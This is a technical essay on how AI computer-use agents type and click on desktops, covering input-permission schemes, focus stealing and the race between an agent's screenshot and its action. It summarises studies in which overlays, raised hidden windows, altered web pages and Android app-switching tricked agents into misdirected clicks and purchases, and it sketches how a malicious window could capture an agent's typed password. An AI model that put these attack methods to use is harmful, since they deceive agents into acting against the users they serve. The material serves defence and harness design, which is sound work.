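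The discussion under that report also shows that KDE Connect and Krfb, a screen-sharing program, store their tokens in files in the user's home directory, where other unsandboxed programs can normally read them. A stolen token might still fail, because the portal tries to check which application is using it. Sariputra found that starting Krfb differently could make the portal mistake it for another application and refuse to restore the session. But this check depends on identifying unsandboxed programs, which Hutterer had called unreliable. I would not count on it as protection against malware, and a user who stores a permanent permission for an agent shouldn't either.

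KDE also had a simpler fault. Szczygieł (2026), in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, requested permanent access on Plasma 6.6.2 and then unticked the box that allows the program to restore the session. The program still received a working token, which gave it the permanent access the user had refused. A KDE developer committed a fix in May 2026.

### macOS and Windows

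On macOS, a program that posts key events to other applications needs the Accessibility permission, which the user grants in System Settings. The permission applies to one program and lasts until the user withdraws it. It covers all applications on the desktop and lets the program read and operate their controls. For a command-line tool, macOS usually checks the terminal application that started it, so approving an agent that runs in a terminal can give other tools in that terminal the same access.

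The user also depends on the list in System Settings being complete, because a permission that the list doesn't show is hard to withdraw. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer updated a Mac from macOS 15.7 to 26.1 and found that his program still had its access but no longer appeared in the list. An Apple support engineer had already warned in the thread that 26.1 had a serious bug in this area.

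On Windows, a program can inject keystrokes with `SendInput` without a permission prompt, but only into programs at or below its own integrity level. This rule is called User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI). Ordinary programs run at medium integrity, and programs that the user starts as administrator run at high. Signed assistive software can get an exemption from the rule.

If a terminal running as administrator takes the focus while an agent without administrator rights is typing, User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) blocks the keystrokes. `SendInput` doesn't identify UIPI as the cause, so the harness may not notice until the next screenshot. Of the permission schemes described here, only UIPI takes the receiving window into account by default. But it does little to prevent the more common accidents, because the user's browser, chat program and normal terminal all run at the same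 integrity level as the agent.

When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default shows the prompt on the secure desktop, a separate screen that ordinary programs can't send input to, so an agent can't approve its own request. The portal specification for Linux doesn't require anything similar. If the portal's permission dialog is an ordinary window, an agent that already controls the keyboard could presumably accept the next program's request by pressing Enter, unless the compositor blocks emulated keystrokes from reaching the dialog.

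### Prompts and automation

The main argument for prompts is that they prevent a program from taking over the keyboard unnoticed. After the prompt, KDE also notifies the user when a program restores a session and shows a system tray icon that lets the user end the session.

Objections to permission prompts come mostly from people whose automation no longer runs by itself. An unattended test can't click "Allow", and Red Hat gave automated testing as one reason to bring restore tokens to its enterprise Linux. In a forum thread titled *Can I permanently approve this alert message?*, a user whose game controller goes through Steam had to approve the same request repeatedly. The solution was a setting under "Application Permissions", which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

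Badly written software can make consent meaningless even where the portal works as intended, by triggering so many permission dialogs that few people will keep reading them. In *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token*, a customer of ConnectWise, which makes remote-support software, reported that GNOME showed about eight dialogs each time the viewer started, because the client kept opening and closing sessions instead of reusing one.

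A contributor to *Questions about UI automation on KWin Wayland*, a discussion on KDE's forum, argued that applications should request each sensitive ability separately and that the desktop should remember the user's answer for each application. He could accept a switch that lets users turn the protection off at their own risk, but he worried that developers would tell everyone to use it instead of requesting the narrower permission they needed. He had seen this happen with accessibility permissions on other systems.

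That worry already has some support, since some agent tools are advertised as working without permission dialogs. This is easy with uinput, because the user runs one setup command as administrator and never sees a prompt again. Running the command is a kind of consent, but it lets every program in the account inject keystrokes. A permanent portal permission is nearly as convenient after the first dialog, and it is meant for a single application and can be withdrawn in the desktop's settings. On GNOME and KDE it is the better choice for an agent, despite the faults in how tokens have worked.

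## Why is it hard to control which window receives the text?

The compositor controls which window has the keyboard focus, and injected text goes to that window. A tool can request focus for a particular window, but it can't lock the focus there while it types. On Wayland, it may not even be able to detect which window has the focus. Text can therefore end up in the wrong window even when there is no attacker.

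### What moves the focus

Suppose the agent has clicked on the "Street" field of the delivery form and is about to type. The ordering program may open a dialog about an unsaved change, and the dialog takes the focus. A program the user started a minute ago may finish loading and open its first window. If a window closes, the compositor has to focus another one. Switching to another workspace, a separate set of windows, moves the focus to a window there. Notification bubbles normally leave the focus alone, but clicking on one usually opens the program behind it.

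The portal's permission dialog can cause the same problem. The user has to click "Allow", and the focus may not return to the previous window afterwards. According to avifenesh (2026), *@agent-sh/computer-use-linux* therefore records the target window before the dialog appears, then restores its focus and checks it. If the check fails, the tool sends no keys.

On some desktops, a window becomes active when the pointer moves over it. By default, Sway and Hyprland work this way, while GNOME and KDE Plasma require a click. According to the documentation of *hypruse*, Ilyas Khallouki's tool server for Hyprland, moving the cursor can be enough to redirect keystrokes. An agent could therefore redirect its own text by moving the pointer out of the way to read a label.

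The focus can also move inside a window. A web page can use a script to move the focus to the next field, as many do when the user enters a one-time code. The compositor doesn't track fields, so a tool that checks only the active window won't detect the change. A tool also can't always return the focus to the right field. For example, *wgaf*, an automation tool for GNOME, can't focus a named field in programs built with GTK4, the current version of GNOME's interface toolkit, because GTK4 rejects the request.

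### Focus stealing

Desktop developers call it focus stealing when a program takes the focus while the user is working in another one. It was a problem long before AI agents. Someone typing a password might find half of it in a chat window that had just opened. Desktops have rules against focus stealing, but all of them still allow some unexpected changes of focus.

On X11, a well-behaved program asks the window manager to activate its window. The request includes the time of the user's last activity in that program, which the window manager can compare with what the user has done since. Newren (2005), a window-manager developer, writes in *Re: focus stealing prevention* that a window whose request is outdated is marked as needing attention instead of getting the focus. Older programs sent zero as the time, so the window manager couldn't tell how old their requests were, and Newren expected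 that ignoring them would break things.

New windows without a timestamp caused similar problems. When the mail program Evolution started slowly, the window manager correctly kept its main window in the background. But Evolution then opened a dialog without a timestamp, and the dialog got the focus. X11 also doesn't enforce these rules, so a program can bypass the window manager and set the focus directly through the X server.

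A Wayland program can't set the focus itself. It needs an activation token, a string from the compositor that links the request to something the user did. If the user clicks on a link in a chat program, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The chat program requests a token and passes along the serial number of the click.
2. The compositor returns a token.
3. The chat program hands the token to the browser.
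4. The browser sends the token back to the compositor and names the window it wants to activate.
5. The compositor decides whether to give that window the focus. If it refuses, it may mark the window as urgent instead.

Activation tokens work badly for an agent's tool server, which usually has no window and so never receives a click that it could cite to request a token. Agent tools therefore tend to request focus through the compositor's own control interface, where one exists. Activation tokens also don't determine whether a newly opened window gets focus. Each compositor has its own policy for that, and many give new windows focus by default.

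Windows lets a program bring its window to the front only under certain conditions, for example if it is already the foreground program or received the last input event. Otherwise, Windows flashes the program's taskbar button. Since macOS 14, the system can refuse an app's request to activate itself, and the active app can yield to another app.

All these rules rely on recent input as a sign of what the user wants, which makes them less useful to an agent. The agent's own clicks and keystrokes will open many of the windows that interrupt it. The desktop generally treats that input as the user's, so it is likely to let the resulting dialog take the focus, even if the agent is still partway through typing an address.

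### Wayland has no general way to ask

A tool could avoid many mistakes by checking which window has the focus. On X11, it can query the X server or the window manager. Standard Wayland has no such request, and the compositor notifies a program of focus changes only in its own windows. This protects the user's privacy, because a background program can't record when someone opens a banking app. However, an agent tool can inject keys through a standard protocol, but no standard protocol lets it check which window will receive them.

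A tool therefore needs a separate method for each desktop, as AutoKey does. computer-use-linux tries up to eleven in a fixed order, skipping any that fail or return nothing. The methods that avifenesh documents include these:

| Desktop | How the tool finds the active window | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | An extension that runs inside GNOME Shell | The user must log out and back in after installing it |
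| KDE Plasma | A temporary script that the tool loads into KWin | KWin's scripting interface must be available on D-Bus |
| Hyprland | The `hyprctl` command | The command must be available in the desktop session |
| Sway | The compositor's control socket | The full window list needs `swaymsg` or `i3-msg` |
| Standard labwc, phoc, river-classic | A Wayland extension for taskbars and similar tools | It gives no process numbers or window positions |
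| Cage | None | The tool doesn't support it |

GNOME has a built-in query for listing windows, but recent versions block ordinary programs from using it, so the tool needs an extension. wgaf's extension loads only on GNOME 50, and GNOME unloads Deskwright's extension when the screen locks, according to Deskwright's PyPI page, so Deskwright temporarily can't get information about the windows. Most of computer-use-linux's methods for other desktops have automated tests, but its developer has tried only a few of them on real desktops.

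Identifying a window can be difficult even with a list of open windows. On compositors that use the taskbar extension, computer-use-linux builds an identifier from the program's name and the window's title. A browser window's title changes with each page, so its identifier does too. If two windows have the same program name and title, the tool selects neither.

The active window also isn't always the one that receives the keys. On Hyprland, a launcher (a search box for starting programs) can take over the keyboard without being an ordinary window. A lock screen doesn't appear in the list of windows or in the separate list of panels and launchers. hypruse checks separately for both and refuses to type if it finds either, but if it can't read the state of the system, it types anyway. Khallouki describes these checks as aids to truthful reporting, not as a sandbox.

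The community project *codex-computer-use-linux* tries to stop Codex from typing into terminals, but it calls this "best effort" because some Wayland compositors don't reveal which application has focus. On those desktops, the code can't tell when to block typing, so the user depends on the model following its written instructions to avoid terminals.

If the agent doesn't query the desktop for the focused window, the model has to infer from the screenshot which window has focus. It can look for a text cursor or a brighter title bar. Hyprland windows have no title bars by default, so the clue may be the colour of a thin border.

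Some tools don't report which window is active, even where the system provides this information. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current developer reference, lists 17 actions that Claude can request. One returns the pointer's position, but none returns the active window. The environment it describes runs on X11, where the harness could easily look up the active window. A developer can add a separate tool for this, but without one Claude has to rely on the screenshot.

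### Focusing and typing are separate steps

An example on xdotool's website uses three commands to put the cursor in Firefox's address bar. The first searches for the Firefox window, the second activates it, and the third sends the input. The second command uses the option `--sync`, which waits until the window is active. This prevents the most obvious error, typing before Firefox is in front, but another window can still become active before the third command runs.

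An agent that clicks on a window and then types can still send the text to the wrong one. Claude can request both actions in one batch, and Anthropic tells developers to skip the remaining actions if one fails. But a click that reaches the wrong window doesn't count as a failure, so the harness still types the text.

Several Linux tools can check which window has the focus just before they type. Deskwright does this for all keyboard input. wgaf does it only if the user sets the option `--window`, and has no equivalent for clicks. *wgaf* lists as a known issue that text goes to whatever has the focus when it is sent.

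These checks are useful because they catch a focus change that has already happened, but they can't guarantee which window receives the text. The usual ways of injecting keystrokes on Linux have no request meaning "type this only if window 7 has the focus". The tool has to check the focus through one interface and then send keys through another, and the focus can move in between. On Hyprland the gap can be short. Khallouki measured about 20 milliseconds to list all windows and 10 to 20 milliseconds to change the focus. The typing that follows usually takes much longer.

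A tool could keep monitoring focus while it types. On X11, computer-use-linux detects focus changes during a call and returns an error, but only after it has sent the text. It sensibly doesn't repeat the text, because part of it may have arrived correctly. It also monitors for programs that grab the keyboard, because a grab can divert the characters while the active window appears unchanged. If this monitoring can't start, the tool types anyway and adds a warning. X11 also has a mode in which keys go to the window under the pointer without any focus event, and computer-use-linux refuses to work in that mode.

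hypruse has a tool that runs several steps in one call and stops if a window unexpectedly opens, closes or moves. It deliberately ignores a simple change of focus. There is a practical reason for that, because many steps are supposed to change the focus. But it means that the sequence can continue after the user switches to a window that was already open.

### How a string gets split

Suppose the agent types a 200-character delivery note, and the user switches to a chat window 0.8 seconds after it starts. In Anthropic's reference implementation, as first released in 2024, the harness passes the text to xdotool with a delay of 12 milliseconds per character. The numbers are then:

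- The whole note takes 200 × 12 ms = 2.4 seconds.
- By the time of the switch, the harness has typed about 800 / 12 ≈ 66 characters.
- The remaining 134 or so go to the chat window.

If the agent then presses Enter, that keystroke also goes to the chat window and may send the rest of the note to a customer. The ordering program is left with only a third of the note. In a terminal or an editor, the stray characters could also act as commands.

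The reference implementation sends text in groups of 50 characters and runs xdotool separately for each group. The harness doesn't check the focus between groups, and it takes a screenshot only after the last one. In this example, the user switches windows during the second group. If the harness checked the focus before each group, it would detect the change after the 100th character, and the chat window would receive about 34 characters instead of 134. At most 50 characters could go to the wrong window after any one switch, however long the text was.

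The longer a string takes to type, the more likely the focus is to move before it is finished. If the focus moves unexpectedly once every five minutes on average, at random times, the chance that a string gets split is 1 − e^(−T/300), where T is the typing time in seconds. That chance is about 0.8% for the 2.4-second note, and the chance of splitting at least one of 50 such notes is about 33%. The five-minute average is invented, and the focus would probably move much less often on a quiet virtual desktop.

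Very long text can also fail because the typing call times out. Orgo, which provides virtual computers for agents, limits each call to 30 seconds, enough for about 2,500 characters at 12 milliseconds per character. Anything longer returns an error, and the computer may have typed only part of the text. A harness that repeats the request after the error could type the beginning twice.

Typing faster leaves less time for the active window to change, but it can also damage the text. According to *wtype(1)* (Vetter, 2020), wtype's default delay is 0 milliseconds, which makes that time much shorter. But avifenesh warns that xdotool without a delay can deliver characters out of order on some X servers, and Orgo recommends longer delays for programs that drop fast keystrokes.

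### Pasting the text in one step

A tool can also put the text on the clipboard and press Ctrl+V. The harness sends four key events (Ctrl down, V down, V up, Ctrl up) whether the note has 20 characters or 2,000. The program that receives the shortcut normally inserts the whole text, so a change of focus can't split it between windows. Deskwright recommends pasting for long text, and computer-use-linux prefers a clipboard method on KDE Plasma. libei's newer text request has a similar advantage for text of up to 254 bytes, if the compositor supports it.

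Pasting makes the error less likely, but more text can end up in the wrong window when it happens. If the user switches to the chat window just before Ctrl+V, the chat window gets all 200 characters instead of 134. This may still be better for a delivery note, because the user can spot and delete one complete block more easily than repair two fragments, but it is worse for a password, because the wrong window then contains all of it instead of half.

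Using the clipboard adds a timing problem. If the user copies something after the tool copies its text but before it sends Ctrl+V, the agent pastes the user's text into the form. The tool also overwrites whatever the user had on the clipboard, and other programs may be able to read the new contents. Many Linux terminals need Ctrl+Shift+V, so the tool still has to detect what kind of window it is pasting into.

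On Wayland, accessing the clipboard can change which window has the focus. Background programs generally can't use the clipboard, so AutoKey relies on a utility called wl-clipboard. If the compositor offers no special clipboard protocol, wl-clipboard gets access by briefly opening a tiny transparent window that takes the focus. A tool that uses wl-clipboard on such a desktop should check the focus again before it pastes.

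### When the user and the agent type at once

When a user and an agent share a desktop, a click by either one can redirect the other's typing. The agent's text may end up in a chat window the user just clicked on, or the user's next words in an order form the agent selected. Rules against focus stealing don't prevent this, because each click looks like a legitimate choice by the person at the computer.

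The user's and the agent's keystrokes can also mix. Someone who types five characters a second leaves 200 milliseconds between keys, and an agent can type "12 Queen Street" in 180. So a user who types "ok" in the chat window at the wrong moment could end up with "o12 Queen Streetk" and might press Enter before noticing.

The developers of these tools mostly ask users not to interfere. *wgaf* recommends not using the desktop while a script is running, and the user can press Escape to stop all its input. Khallouki similarly tells hypruse users not to type while the agent is working. This is good advice, but it removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alongside its user, and it doesn't cover dialogs and other windows that open on their own.

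hypruse has an optional strict mode that makes the agent give way instead. If the pointer or the active window has changed since the tool's last action, it refuses the next one until the agent has looked at the desktop again. This would catch a user who switched windows while the model was deciding what to do. It compares the state between actions, however, so it doesn't protect the rest of a string that the tool has already started to type.

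## What happens if the screen changes after the agent has looked at it?

An agent uses a screenshot to decide what to type, and that screenshot is several seconds old by the time the first key arrives. If the active window has changed in the meantime, the text goes to the wrong place, even if the model read the screenshot correctly. Security researchers call this a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it.

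In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to the file at a certain path, and then opens that path. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a system file, so the program opens the system file instead. Programmers usually fix this by opening the file first and then checking the open file, because the program keeps the same file open even if someone changes what the path points to.

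An agent checks the screen by taking a screenshot, then acts on what it saw by sending an input event. If the screen changes in between, the result is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Typed text is vulnerable to this because it goes to whichever window has the focus when it is sent.

### The observation-to-action gap

The observation-to-action gap is the time between the agent's screenshot and the input event based on it. Most of the gap is the model's thinking time. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu virtual machine, using ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents. The tasks included managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

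Ten tasks with one model is a small sample, but studies of other platforms report similar figures. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested six Android agents and found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step for browser agents at 5 to 15 seconds. Faster models would shorten the gap, but it can't disappear while a model has to interpret a picture before it acts.

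The gap also lasts longer than most typing. The delivery-note example used an invented rate of one unexpected focus change every five minutes. At that rate, the chance of a change is about 2.1% during a 6.51-second gap and 0.8% during the 2.4 seconds of typing.

Clicking the text field just before typing fixes some of these cases. The click makes the right window active again, provided the field is still where the screenshot showed it. An agent that clicks, takes a new screenshot and only then decides what to type loses this protection, because the active window can change again between the click and the typing. Running a batch of actions from one screenshot also lengthens the time between looking and acting, so the fifth action relies on an older picture of the screen than the first.

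### Three attacks on clicks

Xu assumed an attacker who can run ordinary programs in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious application, but can't alter the agent or its connection to the model. In each attack, the attacker's program changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The average gap between screenshot and action is 6.51 seconds, so the agent typically acts about five and a half seconds after the change.

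The first attack puts a new window, or overlay, over the desktop. Xu tried three styles, with 45 trials each. A window that filled the screen received 30 of Claude's 45 clicks. A banner in the corner received none, because Claude was clicking elsewhere. A warning dialog in the middle of the screen also received none, and Xu says Claude reported in most of those trials that it couldn't proceed. This is puzzling, because an agent working from the earlier screenshot shouldn't know about the dialog. Xu also lists the overlay as visible at the time of the screenshot, which contradicts the description of the attack. Some of these trials may therefore show how Claude reacts to a window it can see.

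In the second attack, the attacker's program creates a small hidden window in advance. The agent sees only a checkout page with a "Place Order" button and correctly decides to click it. Before the agent clicks, the program raises its window above the browser, exactly over the button. The window measured 210 by 80 pixels and was, for instance, a prompt to confirm a transfer of $9,999. All 45 of Claude's clicks landed on the attacker's window, and each time Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

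The third attack alters the web page itself. A script switches on a transparent layer that covers the whole page and catches the click, then sends the form to the attacker's address. The page looks the same before and after.

Xu repeated the attacks with two other models:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
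| Page altered | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The large differences in the second row come from where each model clicks. Xu had placed the window where Claude usually clicks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, clicked about 50 pixels lower and often missed the window. Qwen's clicks always landed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge. Qwen's 0% doesn't show that it is safer, because an attacker who measured where a given model clicks could move the window there.

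The attacker couldn't intercept clicks on GNOME's dock, the bar of program icons, because the compositor always draws the dock above ordinary windows, including the attacker's.

### Attacks from a web page

An attacker doesn't always need a program on the user's machine. Jiang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls only a website that the agent visits. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real sites.

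The pages changed in three ways while the model was computing its next action. On some, the layout changed, as when a subscription pop-up covered the link to an article. On others, only a value changed. For example, the price of a plane ticket rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit had decided to buy. On the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed every case with a changed value or an expired code. Seven also failed every layout case, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all of them. These three refer to a button by its identity in the page's structure instead of its coordinates. If the button moves, the click still lands on it, and if the button is gone, the click usually fails, which is much safer than hitting something else. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks by coordinates and failed the layout cases.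 Protection against layout changes therefore depended on how an agent targets its actions, not just on whether it reads the page's structure.

Some of these failures are mild. For example, Jiang and colleagues counted it as a failure if an agent reported a share price that had changed a few seconds earlier. In the case closest to typing, the agent had to enter a value in a Google Sheets cell while other people were editing. The agent can type in the right cell and still overwrite someone's work.

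### Checking again before acting

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the first. It makes three comparisons, and any of them can cancel the click:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click target. If the similarity score falls below 0.92, where 1 means identical, it cancels.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have clearly changed.
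3. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels if a new window has a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in its title.

With Claude, the defence stopped all 135 trials of the first attack and all 45 of the second. The first comparison detected the raised window every time, with an average score of 0.54. The window-list check never detected it, because the hidden window was already on the list when the agent took its screenshot. The defence stopped only one of the 45 page alterations, and only because an unrelated browser animation triggered it. Each check took less than a tenth of a second.

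Xu also ran 30 trials without an attacker and got no false alarms, but 30 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The desktop was also quiet. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is a square of about 64 by 64. A playing video or an incoming chat message would probably change more than that, so the defence might cancel many harmless actions on a desktop that a person is also using.

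Jiang and colleagues built a similar check for web pages. While the model is processing, the browser records changes to the page's elements and their sizes. The harness reads the record just before it acts, and if anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and no attack then succeeded in ten runs of each. Instructing the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, probably because its screenshot doesn't show changes that happen later.

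This check still leaves about 0.13 seconds between reading the record and acting. To test whether an attacker could exploit that gap, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the page changed 13 seconds after the agent's observation and 1,000 in which it changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds after. The attack succeeded twice in the first set and three times in the second. Their simplified model, which assumes the agent's thinking time is spread evenly over those five seconds, predicts that a well-timed change would succeed in up to 0.13 / 5 = 2.6% of attempts, or about 26 in 1,000. They acknowledge that real timing departs from the model, but even 2.6% would be poor odds for an attacker who gets one attempt.

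Xu's check misses changes that don't alter the pixels, and a check that runs inside a web page can't detect another program's window. Neither check can tell a harmless change from a harmful one, and Jiang and colleagues expect refreshing advertisements to cause unnecessary pauses.

### What carries over to typing

Xu measured only where clicks landed, and only on X11, and did not redirect typed text in any trial. The claims below are therefore inferred from how desktops deliver keystrokes, and they should be tested.

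Typing probably makes the attacker's job easier. Qwen missed the raised window because it clicked a few pixels too low, but keystrokes have no coordinates and go to whichever window has the focus. The attacker's window could therefore be anywhere on the screen. Raising a window doesn't necessarily give it the focus, but on X11 a program can set the focus directly. The warning dialog that caught no clicks might catch typed text, because a new dialog often takes the focus. If the agent's text ended with Enter, that could press the dialog's default button.

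Wayland makes the second attack harder against clicks, because an ordinary program can't choose where its window appears or force it above the others. Position doesn't matter for typing, so if the compositor focuses new windows by default, the attacker only has to open one at the right moment.

Xu's defence is much less useful for typing. The comparison that detected the raised window covers the area around a click, but a keystroke has no position on the screen. The harness could use the position of the last click instead, but the agent may have since tabbed to another field.

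Comparing the whole screen would still help, because the attacker's window covered about 0.8% of the screen, four times the threshold. But the focus can also move with almost no visible change. If the ordering program and a terminal are side by side and the user clicks on the terminal, perhaps only the title bars and the text cursor change. An attacker could make the visible change even smaller by using a tiny transparent window, like the one wl-clipboard opens to reach the clipboard.

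The window list doesn't help, because it shows which windows exist but not which one has the focus. A terminal that was open the whole time would pass the check, and so would a new chat window unless its title contained one of the suspicious words.

The third attack needs a change to work on typing, because a transparent layer catches clicks, but keystrokes go to the field that has the focus within the page. A script could move the focus to a hidden field just before the agent types. The browser window would stay active, so even a perfect check of the active window would not detect the change in focus.

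### What the attacker gains

One objection to Xu's scenario is that attackers who can already run programs in the user's session mostly don't need the agent on X11. A malicious program there can send keystrokes itself through XTEST and choose both the text and the moment, whereas racing the agent only lets it redirect whatever the agent was about to type. Any program outside a sandbox can usually read and change the user's files too, so a few misdirected keystrokes give the attacker little more.

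An attacker has more reason to use this attack where the system restricts input injection. On GNOME or KDE Plasma under Wayland, a program can't type into other windows without the portal's permission, and on macOS it needs the Accessibility permission. A program without that permission may still be able to open a window or bring another one to the front. If it does so just before the agent types, the keystrokes go to that window under the agent's permission, making the agent a confused deputy. The system can't block them on permission grounds because they come from a program that the user approved.

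The attacker still can't choose the text, unless the agent follows instructions the attacker has planted on the screen. An address such as "12 Queen Street" does little harm when typed into a terminal. An attacker gains more by receiving the text than by redirecting it to another program. A malicious program could open its own window just before the agent types a password and read what arrives. This would be a real gain on Wayland, where a program can't otherwise read keystrokes meant for another window.

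An attacker has much more reason to use the agent on Android than on a desktop. Qian and colleagues point out that using another program's privileges is optional on a desktop, but Android's sandbox makes it necessary. In their attack, a malicious notes app with no dangerous permissions shows an ordinary button. While the model is processing the screen, the app brings a shopping app to the front with its "Purchase" button in the same place, so the agent's tap buys something. The attack worked every time for single taps on all six agents. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the notes app, since it contains no harmful code and only opens another app.

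Longer attacks were less reliable but still worked often. Qian and colleagues tried 15 tasks, such as sending a text message or installing an app, and every agent carried out at least ten of them. When an agent noticed it was in the wrong app, it often went back to the malicious one and tried again, which gave the attacker another chance.

Agents accepted a confirmation dialog's request to delete files in only one of 60 trials, but in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first claimed that the cache was full and needed cleaning. Qian and colleagues identify the cause as the agent sending its input without verifying which app will receive it. These trials also used taps, but this applies equally to typing on a desktop.

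*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual confused deputy as an agent that acts on one screen element while mistaking it for another. A race can cause this, but so can a model that misjudges a position or a compromised harness that gives the model a false screenshot. In the paper's demonstration, eight lines of code swap the images of two buttons, so the model clicks on what looks like "Acknowledge Alert" and resets an administrator's credentials.

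They consider misjudged positions the main cause and cite a 2025 benchmark in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their target. Current models probably miss less often.

One defence is a separate program that examines each click in two ways. It compares the image around the click with pictures of safe and dangerous buttons, and it compares the model's stated reason for the click with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, either check can block the click. In a test with 260 screenshots of professional software and simulated clicks, a variant of this program blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the right ones. The second check is needed because many buttons look harmless. In 20 test cases with plain grey buttons such as "Send", the image check caught none of the ten dangerous clicks, while the check on the stated reason caught all ten.

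A check on clicks helps very little with an agent that types. Liu and colleagues state that such a check can't detect harm in typed text, including terminal commands, and they don't claim to stop races.

### What a check before typing would need

A check for typing should compare the keyboard focus, which screenshots show only indirectly. The closest existing design comes from Microsoft Research. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records the layout of the desktop with each screenshot. Just before sending input to a coordinate, the tool compares the screen's bounds, the visible windows, their stacking order and the active window with that record. If anything differs, it sends nothing and gives the model a new screenshot. The paper describes this check for input with coordinates, but typed text would need the comparison of the active window even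 more.

Such checks don't necessarily make an agent worse at its tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, the Microsoft tool scored 3.55 points higher on OSWorld 2.0 than CUA Driver, a rival interface, although the two differ in many other ways.

For typing, the harness could work like this:

1. When it takes the screenshot, it records the identifier of every visible window, its position and which one has the focus.
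2. When the model asks to type, the harness works out which window the model means. This is the one under the model's last click or, if there was no click, the one that had the focus in the screenshot.
3. Immediately before the first key, it asks the desktop which window has the focus now. If the answer is a different window, it sends nothing and returns a new screenshot.
4. During long text, it asks again after every group of characters. If the focus has moved, it stops and tells the model how much it has already typed.

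A harness that looks up the active window only right before typing has nothing to compare it with, so it would accept whatever window is active. To detect a change, the harness also has to record an identifier for the window when the agent looks at the screen. That identifier should be more stable than the window's title.

The timing of a check matters as much as the window identity it verifies. A check before the first key could reduce the exposure before typing starts from several seconds to a fraction of a second, but it doesn't cover the 2.4 seconds the harness spends typing the delivery note. At 12 milliseconds per character, checking after every 50 characters limits the time between checks to about 0.6 seconds. A check after the action is still useful, but it can't take back text that has already arrived, and in a terminal the command may already have run.

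No harness is fast enough to close the gap completely, because the focus can still move between the last check and the keystroke. Xu argues that a truly atomic action, one that nothing can interrupt, would require freezing the whole operating system. That is true of the full gap, which includes the model's thinking time. But the desktop can keep changing while the model thinks, as long as the last check and the delivery of the key happen as one step.

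On a Wayland desktop, the compositor both sets the focus and delivers each key, so only it can prevent the focus from changing between a check and the delivery of a key. If a request to type also named the intended window, the compositor could compare that window with the focused one as it delivered each key, and refuse the key if they differed. Jiang and colleagues propose the same idea for browsers. The agent submits an action together with a condition, and the browser carries out the action only if the condition still holds.

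libei's text request would be a good place to add this, since it already carries up to 254 bytes in one piece. With a window identifier attached, the compositor could accept the whole string or reject it. The agent tool would learn only whether its own target still had the focus, so this would also reveal less about the user's other windows than a full list does. uinput couldn't offer the same guarantee, because the kernel doesn't manage windows.

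On GNOME, an extension might be able to check the focus and send the key in a single step without a new protocol, because it runs inside the same program as the compositor and doesn't have to wait for a message from outside. A developer would have to test this, since it depends on how GNOME queues the injected keys.

The compositor could guarantee only which window receives the keystrokes, so the browser would have to check whether the page has moved the focus to a hidden field.

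## What can a typed string do in a terminal, a browser or an editor?

The effect of a typed string depends on the program that receives it. Letters usually appear as text when a text field has focus, but elsewhere they can act as commands. Enter starts a new line in some programs and sends a message or submits an order in others.

Suppose the user asks the agent to type this note into a text file:

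```
Delete the test orders on Friday:
rm -r test-orders
Ask Dana first.
```

The second line is a Linux command that deletes the folder `test-orders` and everything in it. In the note it is only documentation.

The note has 65 characters and three line breaks, one after each line, and typing tools send both in the same way. The Docs.rs documentation for *wrtype 0.1.0*, a typing tool for Wayland, has an example that types a seven-line function as a single string. According to the documentation, the keymaps that wrtype generates include Return (the Enter key) as an ordinary key, alongside the space bar and the letter "a". When a model asks a tool to type several lines, the tool therefore presses Enter several times, without the model requesting that key separately.

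### The same note in five windows

| Window | Letters | Enter | Tab | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | Appear as text | Starts a new line | Inserts an indent | Usually does nothing |
| Shell (bash) | Appear on the command line | Runs the line | Completes a command or file name | Makes the next letter an editing command |
| Vim in Normal mode | Act as commands | Moves down one line | Jumps to a later position in the cursor's history | Cancels an unfinished command |
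| Chat box | Appear in the draft | Usually sends the draft | Usually moves to the next control | Often closes a menu or panel |
| One-line field in a web form | Appear in the field | Usually submits the form | Moves to the next field | Often closes a list of suggestions |

In a text editor, the note appears as the user intended. Code editors are slightly less predictable. Many indent new lines automatically, so code that is already indented can end up indented twice. If a menu of suggestions is open, Enter may insert the selected suggestion, as it does in Neovim.

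In a terminal running bash, a common Linux shell, the first line does nothing until the harness presses Enter. bash then finds no program called "Delete" and prints an error. The harness next types `rm -r test-orders` and presses Enter, which deletes the folder if the terminal's current directory contains one with that name. `rm` doesn't move files to the trash, and it asks for confirmation only in special cases, such as write-protected files. The advice to ask Dana comes last and produces another error. At 12 milliseconds per key, the harness deletes the folder about 0.6 seconds after it starts typing, so a person watching has no realistic chance of stopping it.

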